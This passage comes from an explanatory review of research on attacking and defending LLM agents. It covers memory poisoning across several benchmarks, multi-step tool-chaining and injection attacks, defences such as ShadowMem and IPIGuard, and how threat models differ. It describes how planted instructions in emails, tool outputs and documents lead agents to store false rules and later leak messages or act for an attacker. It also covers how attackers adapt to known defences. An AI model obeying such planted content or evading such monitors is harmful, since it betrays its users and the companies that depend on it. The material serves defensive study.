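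The other two models changed less. GPT-5 refused nearly everything at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until it neared the limit of its context window. It is uncertain how far Grok's refusal rate fell, because Hadeliya and colleagues put the rate with the longest padding at about 10 per cent in their abstract but at half its original level in their results.

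Grok's lower refusal rate may reflect a loss of ability as well as a greater willingness to do harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, it could no longer complete even the harmless versions of the tasks, although its context window nominally holds two million. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. A model that has lost track of its task may decline it, fail at it or do nothing, and a refusal rate counts only the first.

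GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also performed worse when the padding came after the task than when it came before. In an agent's loop, tool outputs accumulate after the user's request, so padding after the task is the more realistic arrangement.

Some agents also refused only after they had begun to act. An agent that declines to send a stolen file may already have found and opened it. These late refusals were rare, but their share grew with longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

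The models don't all change in the same way, so a tester can't correct the refusal rate from a short test with a single adjustment. The experiment can't show that an attacker gains from a long session, because nobody was attacking these agents over many steps and random words are not much like the logs and web pages that fill a real context.

### Defences against longer attacks

In AgentLAB, defences against one-shot attacks had mixed results against longer attacks, which suggests that longer attacks don't work for entirely different reasons. Jiang and colleagues tried two defences against each family of attacks. The table below shows the attacks' success rates, in per cent, averaged over the six models. A dash means that they didn't test the combination.

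| Attack | No defence | Safety reminder in the system prompt | Classifier for malicious prompts | Repeating the user's request | Scanner for planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 56 | 24 | 53 | – | – |
| Tool chaining | 91 | 72 | 54 | – | – |
| Objective drifting | 56 | – | – | 33 | 15 |
| Task injection | 54 | – | – | 47 | 12 |
| Memory poisoning | 51 | – | – | 32 | 38 |

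The classifier, Llama Guard, made almost no difference to intent hijacking but substantially reduced successful tool chaining. The safety reminder more than halved successful intent hijacking, but most tool-chaining attacks still worked. With the reminder, intent hijacking succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 6.9 per cent of cases and tool chaining in 57.9 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for one-shot attacks are difficult to adapt to long ones. The scanner is an exception, since it stopped most task injection and objective drifting. Both attacks rely on text the agent reads from its environment, and a scanner can catch one piece of that text even if the attack has several. Jiang and colleagues didn't run the same defences against the one-shot attack, so they can't tell how much protection was lost because the attack was longer.

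The scanner that keeps attack success rates low may also stop the agent from completing many ordinary tasks, as happened in AgentDojo. When Wang and colleagues tested a similar scanner on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of AgentLAB's injection attack fell from 98.2 to 35.7 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 62.2 to 24.3 per cent.

### A defence that keeps track of earlier steps

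Wang and colleagues designed their own defence, ShadowMem, for attacks that are only recognizable over several steps. A judge that reread the agent's whole history before every action could spot such attacks, but the total amount of reading would grow with the square of the number of steps. A judge that saw only the latest step would be cheap but would miss them. ShadowMem keeps a short set of security notes, separate from the agent's own memory, and updates them as the agent works:

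mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

(dₜ, eₜ) = J(aₜ | mₜ)

Before step t, the memory manager M combines the old notes, mₜ₋₁, with what happened in the previous step, sₜ₋₁, into new notes. The judge J then reads the new notes and the agent's proposed action, aₜ, and returns a decision, dₜ, with an explanation, eₜ. If the judge rejects the action, the agent stops before taking it. In the strategy document example, the notes record that the file is confidential and that the recipient works elsewhere, and the judge blocks the email.

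One small model, Qwen3-4B, serves as both the judge and the memory manager. Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the judge for correct decisions and the memory manager for notes that led to correct decisions later. ShadowMem reduced the success rate of tool-chaining attacks from 100 to 8.3 per cent, while the agent still completed 94.4 per cent of its ordinary tasks.

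The training was essential, because without it the same system stopped every ordinary task as well as every attack. The notes contributed less. A trained judge that read the full history instead of notes reduced the attack success rate to 16.7 per cent, though it interrupted more legitimate work and used nearly twice as many tokens.

For injection, Wang and colleagues compared ShadowMem with several existing defences. Each cell below gives the percentage of AgentLAB's long-horizon injection attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

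| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 / 62.2 | 92.9 / 75.7 | 92.9 / 86.5 |
| Scanner for planted instructions | 35.7 / 24.3 | 16.1 / 29.7 | 3.6 / 24.3 |
| IPIGuard | 0.0 / 56.8 | 3.6 / 73.0 | 1.8 / 78.4 |
| ShadowMem | 0.0 / 59.5 | 0.0 / 73.0 | 0.0 / 86.5 |

ShadowMem has the best results, but IPIGuard comes close, even though it wasn't designed for long-horizon attacks. It suppresses planted instructions in tool outputs before they reach the agent. A defence can therefore succeed against injection without tracking the whole attack, provided it keeps the planted text from influencing the agent at each step. The case for a defence with memory is stronger for tool chaining, which has no planted text to remove.

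ShadowMem's success rates come from tests with the same kinds of attack it was trained on. Many of ShadowMem's researchers also worked on AgentLAB, so the injection attack and the defence come largely from the same group. The tool-chaining test had only 18 ordinary tasks, so a completion rate of 94.4 per cent means the agent failed one. Independent testers using unfamiliar attacks might get worse results.

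When Wang and colleagues tested attackers who knew how ShadowMem worked, the injection attack still never succeeded, but the success rate for tool chaining rose to 12.5 per cent. It reached 25 per cent when a stronger automated attacker could also read ShadowMem's notes and the judge's explanations. In one tool-chaining case, the user gave an innocent reason for deleting a confidential file, and nothing in the agent's history contradicted it. ShadowMem can compare an action with what the agent has seen, but it can't check a user's claims about the outside world.

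The tool-chaining attacks averaged 3.4 turns, and the longest had 24, far fewer steps than an agent might take in several hours of work. Wang and colleagues also left memory poisoning and goal drift out of their tests, so ShadowMem's results don't cover an attack that starts in one session and causes harm in another.

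## What have tests of attacks through memory found?

Agents often store malicious content they come across during ordinary work, and many act on it in a later session. How often this happens depends heavily on the memory system, the model and the attack. In tests published in 2026, the share of attempts that changed an agent's later behaviour ranged from 0% to 100%.

These tests follow the same basic plan. The agent encounters the attacker's content in one session. The tester then ends that session, keeps the agent's memory, and makes a harmless request in a new one.

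### The stages of a memory attack

An attack through memory has to pass four stages: the agent encounters the malicious content, the agent stores it, the harness retrieves it into the prompt of a later session, and the agent behaves differently because of it. If somebody notices the attack, the fifth stage is repair, which means removing the malicious content without losing useful memories. A test that reports only the final outcome doesn't show at which stage an attack failed.

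Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured the stages separately. They compare these attacks to stored cross-site scripting, an old weakness of websites in which an attacker saves malicious code on a page and it runs later in the browser of anyone who opens the page. They write the overall success rate as a product:

successes ÷ attempts = (writes ÷ attempts) × (retrievals ÷ writes) × (successes ÷ retrievals)

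Their benchmark, XSPI-Bench, has 486 cases set in online shopping, travel and finance, and they ran it on five models. On average, the agent wrote the malicious content to its stored state in 77.4 per cent of attempts. The content returned to the prompt in 86.3 per cent of those cases, and it changed the agent's behaviour in 64.6 per cent of the cases where it returned. The whole attack succeeded in 41.9 per cent of attempts. (Multiplying the three averages gives about 43, because an average of products is not the same as a product of averages.)

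Agents that behave very differently can have similar overall attack success rates. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 stored the content only 37.0 per cent of the time but acted on it every time it was retrieved. Llama-3.1-8B stored the content 96.3 per cent of the time but acted on it in only 39.6 per cent of the cases where it was retrieved. The overall success rate was 34.6 per cent against GLM-5.1 and 28.4 per cent against Llama-3.1-8B. GLM-5.1's main protection was that it usually did not store the content, so an attacker who got the content stored would almost always succeed.

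The attacker's aim also mattered. Attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35.5 per cent for attacks that tried to change the agent's actions and 6.8 per cent for attacks that tried to change its preferences. Xie and colleagues suggest that an agent can accept a false fact as it is, whereas a planted preference has to replace the criteria the agent already uses.

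Whether malicious content reached the prompt also depended on where the agent had stored it. The harness loads some stored files into every session, and malicious content in those files always reached the prompt. Content that the agent had to search for reached it only about half the time. When it didn't, the agent had usually not run a search.

### Two agents with the same model

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model in both. Its benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases. The attacker can place text in web pages, emails, files and other material the agent reads, but can't see the agent's memory or reasoning and doesn't know which model it uses.

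MPBench has two phases. In the write phase, the agent does a task, and a language model then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In the retrieval phase, a new session begins with a related request, and the tester checks whether the agent's response reflects the instruction. Dash and colleagues call the write-phase result the attack success rate, although at that point the agent has only stored the instruction. They calculate the retrieval-phase rate only for cases in which the agent stored it.

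| Average over the classes of attack, in per cent | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stored the malicious content | 34.25 | 66.67 |
| Later behaviour changed, where the agent had stored it | 17.40 | 64.70 |

Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes. Hermes was twice as likely as OpenClaw to store malicious content, but attacks on it were about eight times as likely to succeed from start to finish.

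Hermes saves information more freely than OpenClaw. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make memory useful over long tasks also make an agent easier to poison. That is plausible, but the two systems differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

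The systems differed most on false information that looked like an ordinary fact and contained no instruction to remember it. OpenClaw stored it in 8.33 per cent of cases and Hermes in 64.50 per cent.

MPBench simplifies how the attack reaches the agent. In the email, Slack and web cases, the tester puts the malicious text next to the user's request, labeled as untrusted data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. An agent that fetched the same text itself, without the label, might be easier or harder to fool.

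### Rates that count only stored rules

In MemHarmBench, the source of the expense report example, Wang and colleagues combined 24 attack templates with 12 settings to make 288 cases. In 192 cases, the attack comes from an external document, and in the other 96 it comes from an instruction attributed to a low-privilege collaborator. They ran every case three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code, using both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with each agent.

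When agents had stored a rule from a document, they followed it in the later session between 59.38 and 76.39 per cent of the time, depending on the agent and model. In an average of 55.71 per cent of these episodes, they followed the rule while completing the task normally.

These rates are high partly because the user asks the agent to adopt the imported conventions, as in the expense report example, and the tester prompts the agent once more if it doesn't store the rule. They also leave out every attempt in which the agent still stored nothing, but Wang and colleagues publish the counts, so it is possible to work out the rate for all attempts:

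| Agent and model | Attempts | Rule stored | Rule followed later | Followed, % of stored | Followed, % of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 576 | 480 | 360 | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 576 | 432 | 330 | 76.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 576 | 528 | 330 | 62.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 576 | 480 | 285 | 59.4 | 49.5 |

OpenClaw with Gemini is nearly 14 points more vulnerable than Claude Code with GPT-5 by the published rate, but the attacker succeeded 330 times against each. The rates differ because Claude Code stored more of the rules and followed a smaller share of those it stored.

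The last column is based on the assumption that an attack fails if the agent hasn't visibly stored the rule, which is usually, but not always, true. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues put the malicious instruction in an image on a shopping page. The agent still made the attacker's choice in six of the 114 runs in which they found no stored rule.

This experiment also included runs without an attack. The agent chose the attacker's product in 2.5 per cent of runs with a clean image and 40 per cent of runs with the malicious image, so the attack caused nearly all of the choices in the malicious-image runs. The agent got no second prompt this time, and only its memory carried over to the new session.

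Wang and colleagues also tested whether planted rules fade, by running up to four unrelated sessions in Claude Code between storing the rule and making the final request. With GPT-5, Claude Code followed the rule in 30 per cent of runs, down from 35 per cent. Four sessions is a short interval for an assistant that someone uses every day.

### Immediate success and later reach

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed agents for much longer. It joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences, called trajectories, of 3 to 60 sessions each. The attacker is an outsider who adds text to the result of one tool call, normally in the first session, and does nothing after that.

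MemoryDojo compares five memory systems, the software that controls what information an agent keeps and how the agent finds it again. A-MEM stores linked notes, Mem0 extracts short facts, and Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta always keeps a small core memory in the prompt and also searches archives. Memora links its facts to records of the sessions they came from.

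Yang and colleagues use four measures for what happens after the attacker's text appears:

- Insertion success is the share of runs in which the memory system stores the text, or at least part of its meaning, when the session ends.
- Retrieval success is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns any of it.
- Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants in at least one later session.
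- Task-level reach is the share of all later sessions in which the agent does so.

If an agent obeys the attacker in one of ten later sessions, the run counts fully towards behavioural reach, but only one session in ten counts towards task-level reach. Most other benchmarks measure immediate success, which is whether the agent obeys in the session where it first reads the attacker's text.

The table gives results in per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna, from 93 trajectories that each stay in one environment. For the optimised attacks, Yang and colleagues tuned the text to each memory system.

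| Memory system | Basic: immediate | Basic: task-level reach | Basic: behavioural reach | Optimised: immediate | Optimised: task-level reach | Optimised: behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.27 | 21.02 | 45.70 | 19.35 | 44.01 | 70.97 |
| Graphiti | 23.12 | 7.76 | 24.73 | 4.30 | 9.31 | 30.11 |
| Letta | 24.19 | 15.30 | 16.67 | 25.81 | 46.26 | 50.54 |
| Mem0 | 20.97 | 7.90 | 14.52 | 9.68 | 21.02 | 39.78 |
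| Memora | 23.12 | 20.38 | 38.71 | 24.73 | 29.76 | 66.67 |

The optimised attack on Graphiti succeeded immediately in 4 of 93 runs (4.30 per cent) but affected a later session in 28 (30.11 per cent), so a test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of the affected runs.

Some of that gap arises because an attack gets only one chance to work immediately but, in these trajectories, an average of more than seven chances to work later. Task-level reach corrects for this, and at 9.31 per cent it is still about double the immediate rate. Yang and colleagues also selected the optimised text for its effect on later tasks, so its better performance there is not surprising.

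The basic attacks, by contrast, were more likely to succeed immediately than in any given later session on all five memory systems. The optimised attack also showed this pattern when Yang and colleagues tried it on Graphiti with a different model, GPT-5.4-mini. It succeeded immediately in 50.54 per cent of runs and reached a later session in only 2.15 per cent. A test that measured only later sessions would have given that agent an excellent score despite the immediate successes.

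How often a system stored an attack was a poor guide to whether the attack was later retrieved or acted on. Graphiti stored the basic attack in 98 per cent of runs but returned it in only a third of later sessions. It keeps a full record of each session, but its searches return short statements about how things are related, which can leave out the planted instruction. Even when the planted text was returned, agents using four of the five systems acted on it only about a quarter of the time, and agents using Mem0 did so 14 per cent of the time.

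### Why memory systems change places

Letta had the highest task-level reach of the five systems under the optimised attack, at 46.26 per cent. It also had the highest reach, at 14.29 per cent, when Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from different environments. When they repeated the mixed tasks with a memory that already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, the attack on Letta never worked in a later session.

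With the conversation history, the attacker's text still got into Letta's memory in 96 per cent of runs, but Letta returned it in only 8 per cent of later sessions, compared with 56 per cent without the history. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta moved into its core memory. Letta's task-level reach also fell, from 46.26 to 6.65 per cent, when the attack came halfway through a trajectory instead of at the start.

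A tester who always started with an empty memory would therefore rank Letta as the most dangerous of the five systems by this measure, though it could be the safest for someone who has used their assistant for months. The same long history protected Memora less well, and the attack still affected at least one later session in 45.16 per cent of runs.

The ranking can also change with the choice of measure. In the mixed tasks without a history, Letta had the highest task-level reach, but its failures were concentrated in fewer runs. The attack reached a later session in 37.90 per cent of Letta runs and 60.48 per cent of Memora runs.

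Ordinary sessions that come after an attack may give less protection than those that come before it. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in an email assistant's memory, then ran up to 100 harmless sessions before giving the attack a chance to work. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, success rates stayed high and showed no steady decline. In MemoryDojo's mixed tasks, however, task-level reach declined over time for four of the five systems. Letta's stayed at around 15 per cent, probably because its core memory is included in every prompt.

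### Repairing a poisoned memory

Suppose a supplier's document describes a payment procedure that expires at the end of June, and the agent stores the procedure without the date. In July it sends a payment to an account no longer in use. The user could have prevented this by asking the agent to remove outdated rules, provided the agent removed the right one and kept its other information about the supplier.

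This example comes from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the only one of this section's seven benchmarks that tests repair. Each of its 310 cases has three parts. In the first, the agent meets malicious content during an ordinary task and may store it. If it does, the tester makes two copies of the poisoned memory. In the second part, the agent uses one copy for a new task in which it could act on the malicious rule. In the third, it uses the other copy and gets a general repair request that doesn't identify the rule.

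Chen and colleagues tested 24 configurations, combining OpenClaw and Hermes with four memory systems and three models. Averaged over these, the attack progressed as follows, in per cent of all cases:

- the agent wrote something to memory: 91.1
- the malicious content was in memory afterwards: 84.2
- the agent recalled it in the later task: 76.1
- the agent adopted it: 53.7
- the attack had its intended outside effect: 50.3

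The last step requires evidence from a simulated service, such as a record of a sent message, and not just the agent's statement that it sent one. More attacks failed between the agent recalling the rule and adopting it than at any other step, so the model's judgement stopped more of them than the memory systems did.

When the agent had stored malicious content, it later removed or neutralised that content in 86.3 per cent of cases, but it did so while keeping all the useful memories in only 56.1 per cent. A test that checked only for removal would have overstated the rate of successful repair by about 30 percentage points.

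The same memory system could do very well in one agent and badly in another. With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, OpenClaw repaired 93.26 per cent of its poisoned memories and Hermes repaired 23.97 per cent. Resistance to attack also depended on the agent. Replacing OpenClaw's built-in memory with Mem0 lowered the attack success rate with all three models, but the same change in Hermes raised it from 34.8 to 48.7 per cent with MiniMax-M3. A score for a memory system alone would therefore not mean much.

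Chen and colleagues ran each case once per configuration, so small differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results, though both were among the models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgements matched those of human annotators about 91 per cent of the time.

Repair may also be harder in practice than in MemSecBench, which attempts it straight after the agent stores the malicious content. Yang and colleagues found that an agent that obeys a planted instruction may store a record of having done so, and that record can later serve as a second copy. Under the optimised attack on Letta, more than half of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved a copy of this kind, which deleting the original entry would not have removed.

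### Filters for malicious text

Detectors built for ordinary prompt injection miss many attacks on memory. Xie and colleagues tested four open-source detectors, and the best one flagged 14.8 per cent of attacks when the content first arrived and 36.2 per cent when it returned in a later session. In MPBench, PromptArmor, a detector that uses a large language model, caught 67.67 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless inputs. It caught 84.44 per cent of the attacks that contained explicit instructions but only 42.50 per cent of those that looked like ordinary information.

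Dash and colleagues then retrained or adapted three of their four detectors for memory poisoning. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 38.33 to 47.67 per cent, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 0.33 to 5.33 per cent. PromptArmor's detection rate fell. The researchers conclude that inspecting incoming text is itself the problem, because a false company policy can be worded exactly like a true one.

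*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why filters fail. Its 1,227 cases have three levels of difficulty. At the first, the attacker plants one plainly harmful record. At the second, the attacker splits the harmful content over several records that look harmless separately. For example, one record might mention that a company has two servers, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the attacker's address as the newer server's. At the third level, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the end-of-month accounts. The attacker can reach the agent through user messages, tool outputs or messages from other agents, but can't edit the memory directly.

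Without a defence, ten models gave the attacker's answer in 54.67 to 66.87 per cent of cases. When nobody had tampered with the memory, the same models gave the right answer more than 91 per cent of the time. Checking each record for consistency before storing it stopped many plainly harmful records but did not reliably stop the split or delayed attacks.

To find out how records work together, Gao and colleagues remove them from the retrieved set and measure how much the agent's answer changes. Let Δᵢ be the change from removing record i, Δⱼ the change from removing record j, and Δᵢⱼ the change from removing both. The interaction between them is

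Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

A changed answer scores 1 and an unchanged answer scores 0. If an attack needs both records, removing either or both stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either record is enough by itself, removing only one changes nothing, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A positive value is therefore a sign of a split attack.

For delayed attacks, Gao and colleagues compare a record's influence in the triggering situation with its influence in a normal one. Both calculations depend on the later request, so they help explain an attack after it has happened. A filter has to accept or reject a record before anyone has made that request.

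### Limits on what the agent can store or do

In *Trojan Hippo*, Das and colleagues tested defences that don't depend on recognising malicious text. In their attack, the attacker emails a user who has an AI email assistant. The assistant reads the email and stores an instruction. When the user later discusses a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. The attacker knows the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory, and can prepare a different attack for each defence.

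There were four defences:

- User's words only: the memory system stores what the user writes, but not the assistant's replies or anything it reads.
- No storage after reading email: once the assistant has opened the inbox, nothing more from that session goes into memory.
- Short memories: each stored item has a limit of 80 characters.
- Blocked sending: the harness marks memories from sessions in which the assistant read email. The assistant can't send email in a session where it has opened the inbox or retrieved a marked memory.

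Each cell below gives two percentages for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack success rate and then the average share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The attack had to survive 100 harmless sessions. The four types of memory are a list that the assistant updates with a tool; Mem0; a searchable store of past conversations; and a running history of the most recent text. A dash means the defence doesn't apply.

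| Defence | List | Mem0 | Searchable store | Running history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 74 | 80 / 94 | 85 / 99 | 100 / 86 |
| User's words only | – | 10 / 76 | 5 / 89 | 5 / 75 |
| No storage after reading email | 0 / 54 | 5 / 66 | 5 / 71 | 0 / 57 |
| Short memories | 85 / 59 | 20 / 79 | 30 / 89 | – |
| Blocked sending | 0 / 51 | 0 / 65 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 57 |

Without defences, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5-mini than against Gemini, at rates of 15 to 85 per cent, and the defences brought nearly all of GPT-5-mini's rates to zero. Across both models, attacks succeeded at most 5 per cent of the time in 23 of the 28 combinations of defence and memory. The limit on length was the weakest defence. With the list, it made Gemini worse at ordinary tasks and did nothing to stop the attack.

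The averages hide how some of these defences fail. Das and colleagues measured seven kinds of task, and blocked sending left some of them untouched but made it impossible to read an email and then reply to it. They therefore also report the harmonic mean,

7 ÷ (1/u₁ + 1/u₂ + … + 1/u₇)

where each u is the share of one kind of task that the assistant completes. By convention the harmonic mean is zero if any of these shares is zero, and with blocked sending it was zero for every type of memory. That might be acceptable for an assistant that only sorts and summarises email, but not for one that has to answer it.

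Blocked sending is the only one of the four defences with a formal proof of security, because an assistant that has retrieved a marked memory cannot email anything to the attacker. The proof doesn't cover attacks that send nothing. In the expense report example, the agent only has to put the wrong name in a summary for its own user, which this defence wouldn't prevent.

The rates come from small tests, with five sensitive subjects and four test cases for each, so 5 per cent is one successful attack out of 20. The results also depended on the order of the harmless sessions. When Das and colleagues shuffled them 20 times, the standard deviation of the success rate was 43 percentage points for the searchable store and 33 for the running history. The drop from 85 to 5 per cent is far too large to come from one or two cases, but the difference between two defences at 0 and 5 per cent is a single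 case, so it means very little.

### Common features and differences

All seven projects use simulated services or invented data, and all check the agent's behaviour after the session in which the attack arrived. Several also test the same software. MPBench, MemSecBench and MemHarmBench test OpenClaw, while MemSecBench, MemoryDojo and Trojan Hippo test Mem0. Their results still differ. Mem0 kept the malicious content in 67 to 96 per cent of cases across MemSecBench's configurations and in 48 to 94 per cent across MemoryDojo's.

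| Benchmark | Size | How the malicious content arrives | What the main success rate divides by |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSPI-Bench | 486 cases | User input, outside content or tools | All attempts |
| MPBench | 3,240 cases | Outside content | All cases for storage, stored cases for later behaviour |
| MemPoison | 1,227 cases | User messages, tool outputs or other agents | All cases |
| MemSecBench | 310 cases | Mainly files or direct instructions | All cases |
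| MemHarmBench | 288 cases | A document or a collaborator's instruction | Cases in which the agent stored the rule |
| MemoryDojo | 155 trajectories | One tool output | All runs, or all later sessions |
| Trojan Hippo | 20 test cases per type of memory | One email | All test cases |

The user's part in the attack also differs. In MemHarmBench, the user unknowingly authorises the false rule. In MemoryDojo, the user asks for something unrelated, and the memory system saves the attacker's text in its normal record of the session. A stricter rule about whose instructions an agent may store could prevent attacks like those in MemoryDojo, but it might not prevent those in MemHarmBench, where the user appears to have given permission.

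## Is there an agreed threat model for agents?

Researchers and standards bodies share much of the vocabulary, but they haven't agreed on which attackers a test of an agent should include. In one study of memory poisoning, the attacker may know the agent's system prompt and defences, while in another the attacker may not know which model the agent uses.

The general idea of a threat model isn't controversial. Shahriar and colleagues include in theirs the attacker's identity, aims and access, along with whatever the system accepts without checking. The disagreement is over the details, and there are more of them to specify for an agent that runs for hours and keeps information from earlier sessions than for a chatbot.

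### What a threat model has to fix

A threat model should first name the attacker's entry point. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six parties who could turn against an agent: its developer, the operator who deploys it, the user, another agent, a supplier of software or models, and anyone who can alter the agent's environment. An agent should trust the developer most and the environment least. Chu argues that most agents in effect do the opposite, because the harness adds tool outputs to the prompt without marking them as less trustworthy. The entry point can completely change a test's result. In AgentLAB, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored every instruction that an outsider planted, but a malicious user could often lead it through a harmful task in small steps.

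The threat model also has to include what the attacker sees while the agent works. A malicious user sees every reply, but someone who emails the agent may see nothing unless it writes back, so they can't tell whether to try again or what to change.

Another part of a threat model is how often the attacker can act and in which steps or sessions. Chu has one entry for this, persistence, which is either one-shot (a single interaction) or persistent (a campaign over several sessions). Neither value fits an attacker who acts once and causes harm weeks later well. For example, Chu labels the poisoning of a document store persistent, although the attacker may only need to add the documents once. A threat model for long-horizon attacks should record the attacker's actions separately from the delay before the harm.

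A threat model also needs a separate entry for what the attacker knows about the defence. Security researchers usually call attackers black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the system. Shahriar and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker with partial knowledge, such as the system prompt or the format of the tools. Chu uses it for an attacker who knows the system's architecture but not the model's weights. Neither definition specifies whether the attacker knows that a scanner will read the planted text, or has a copy of the scanner to practise on.

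Attackers' objectives are often defined too broadly to test. Chu uses three traditional categories from computer security: confidentiality (the attacker extracts private data), integrity (the attacker alters the agent's behaviour) and availability (the attacker disrupts its work). Chu finds that attacks on integrity dominate in every part of an agent, so the category does little to distinguish one attack from another. It covers both a wrong name in an expense summary and a diverted payment. A test needs a narrower objective, with a definite event that counts as success.

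Finally, the victim isn't always the user. Chu describes a customer-support agent that reads a receipt attached to a customer's ticket. Hidden text in the receipt makes the agent remember to approve that customer's larger refunds without checking them. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, the agent approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Here the user is the attacker and the company loses the money. Asking the user to confirm each payment would help if the user were the victim, but it would be useless here.

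### Five published attackers

The table compares the attackers in five tests on these six points. The ShadowMem column describes the strongest attacker in its tool-chaining test. The last row follows from the test cases.

| | AgentDojo | MPBench | MemoryDojo | Trojan Hippo | ShadowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Emails, files or web pages | Web pages, emails, files and similar material | One tool output | One email | The user's messages |
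| What the attacker sees | Nothing while the agent works | Not the agent's memory or reasoning | Nothing they can act on | Whatever the assistant emails to them | The agent's replies and the defence's notes and explanations |
| Interventions | Once, before the task | Once, in the session before the harm | Once, normally in the first of 3 to 60 sessions | Once, up to 100 harmless sessions before the harm | Repeated, over several turns |
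| Knowledge of the system and defence | Same text whatever the defence | Doesn't know the model | The memory system, in the optimised attacks | System prompt, tools, type of memory and defence | How the defence works |
| Objective | Complete a set task, such as emailing out personal details | Change a later response | Make the agent act for the attacker in later sessions | Obtain private messages | Complete a harmful task in harmless-looking steps |
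| Who is harmed | The user | The user | The user | The user | Often the user's employer |

AgentDojo and MemoryDojo have very similar attackers, who plant text in advance and can't revise it. The main difference is that AgentDojo observes the agent for only one task, while MemoryDojo may observe it for 60 sessions. A threat model that described only the attacker's powers would miss this difference, which determines whether the test can detect memory poisoning.

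The attacker's knowledge, listed in the table's knowledge row, affects how reassuring a low success rate is. In Trojan Hippo, the attacker could prepare a different attack for each defence, so a defence that held up there passed a harder test than a filter tested on text written without that filter in mind.

### What attack papers usually assume

Most published attacks require few privileges. Of the 86 papers on threats to agents in Shahriar and colleagues' survey, 77 state how much access the attacker has to the model:

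- 51.9 per cent (40 papers) let the attacker send queries and read the replies, and nothing more.
- 27.3 per cent (21 papers) give the attacker no access to the model.
- 15.6 per cent (12 papers) assume white-box access, which includes the model's weights or gradients.
- 5.2 per cent (4 papers) assume grey-box access.

Some attacks need other privileges. The attacker needs training or gradient access in 20.9 per cent of the papers, the ability to run tools in 5.8 per cent, a channel between agents in 3.5 per cent, and the ability to write to memory in 2.3 per cent. These percentages fit a total of 86 papers, in which case 2.3 per cent is two papers.

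Counting only papers that assume memory-write access can miss research on memory poisoning, because most memory attacks don't require the attacker to edit the memory directly. Shahriar and colleagues describe one called MINJA, in which an ordinary user attacks an agent whose memory several people share. The attacker sends normal-looking queries that lead the agent to store malicious records, which later affect another user. The agent stored the records in 98.2 per cent of attempts, and the attack's average success rate was 76.8 per cent.

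Researchers probably prefer to study weak attackers partly because it is convenient. They can study a black-box attack without a copy of the model's weights, a way to train the model or special monitoring equipment. Convenience may also explain the choice of entry point. In the 74 papers that describe one, 56.8 per cent of attacks come through the user's query or the system prompt.

But weak attackers are also realistic, since someone trying to hijack a commercial assistant rarely has its weights. Shahriar and colleagues point out that when researchers assume more access, the attack usually requires it. Installing a backdoor during training, for instance, requires access to the training.

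These counts describe researchers' choices, so they don't measure how often real attackers have each kind of access. The assumed access also matters more when an attack fails than when it succeeds. A better-informed attacker can presumably hijack any agent that an attacker who knows almost nothing can, and might also succeed where that attacker fails.

Researchers' objectives vary more than their assumptions about access. Among the 79 papers that state an objective, 65.8 per cent include making the agent take an unauthorized action, 46.8 per cent include stealing data, 35.4 per cent include causing financial harm and 17.7 per cent include putting the agent out of service. The shares for all eight objectives that Shahriar and colleagues counted add up to about 250 per cent, or about 2.5 objectives per paper. A single success rate for such a paper could therefore combine different kinds of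 harm, such as a leaked address and a stolen payment.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude that one threat model dominates the literature. In it, the attacker is an outsider with no special privileges who uses channels the agent already reads to make it act without authorization or leak data. This is the closest the field has to an agreed threat model, but it does not specify how often the attacker can act, what they know about the defence or who bears the loss.

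### Seven layers and four timescales

Chu's survey, which covers research up to April 2026, pays more attention to time. It sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent under attack, which Chu calls a layer, and by the delay between planting the malicious content and causing the harm. There are four time classes:

- T1: the harm occurs in the same call to the model.
- T2: the harm occurs later in the same session.
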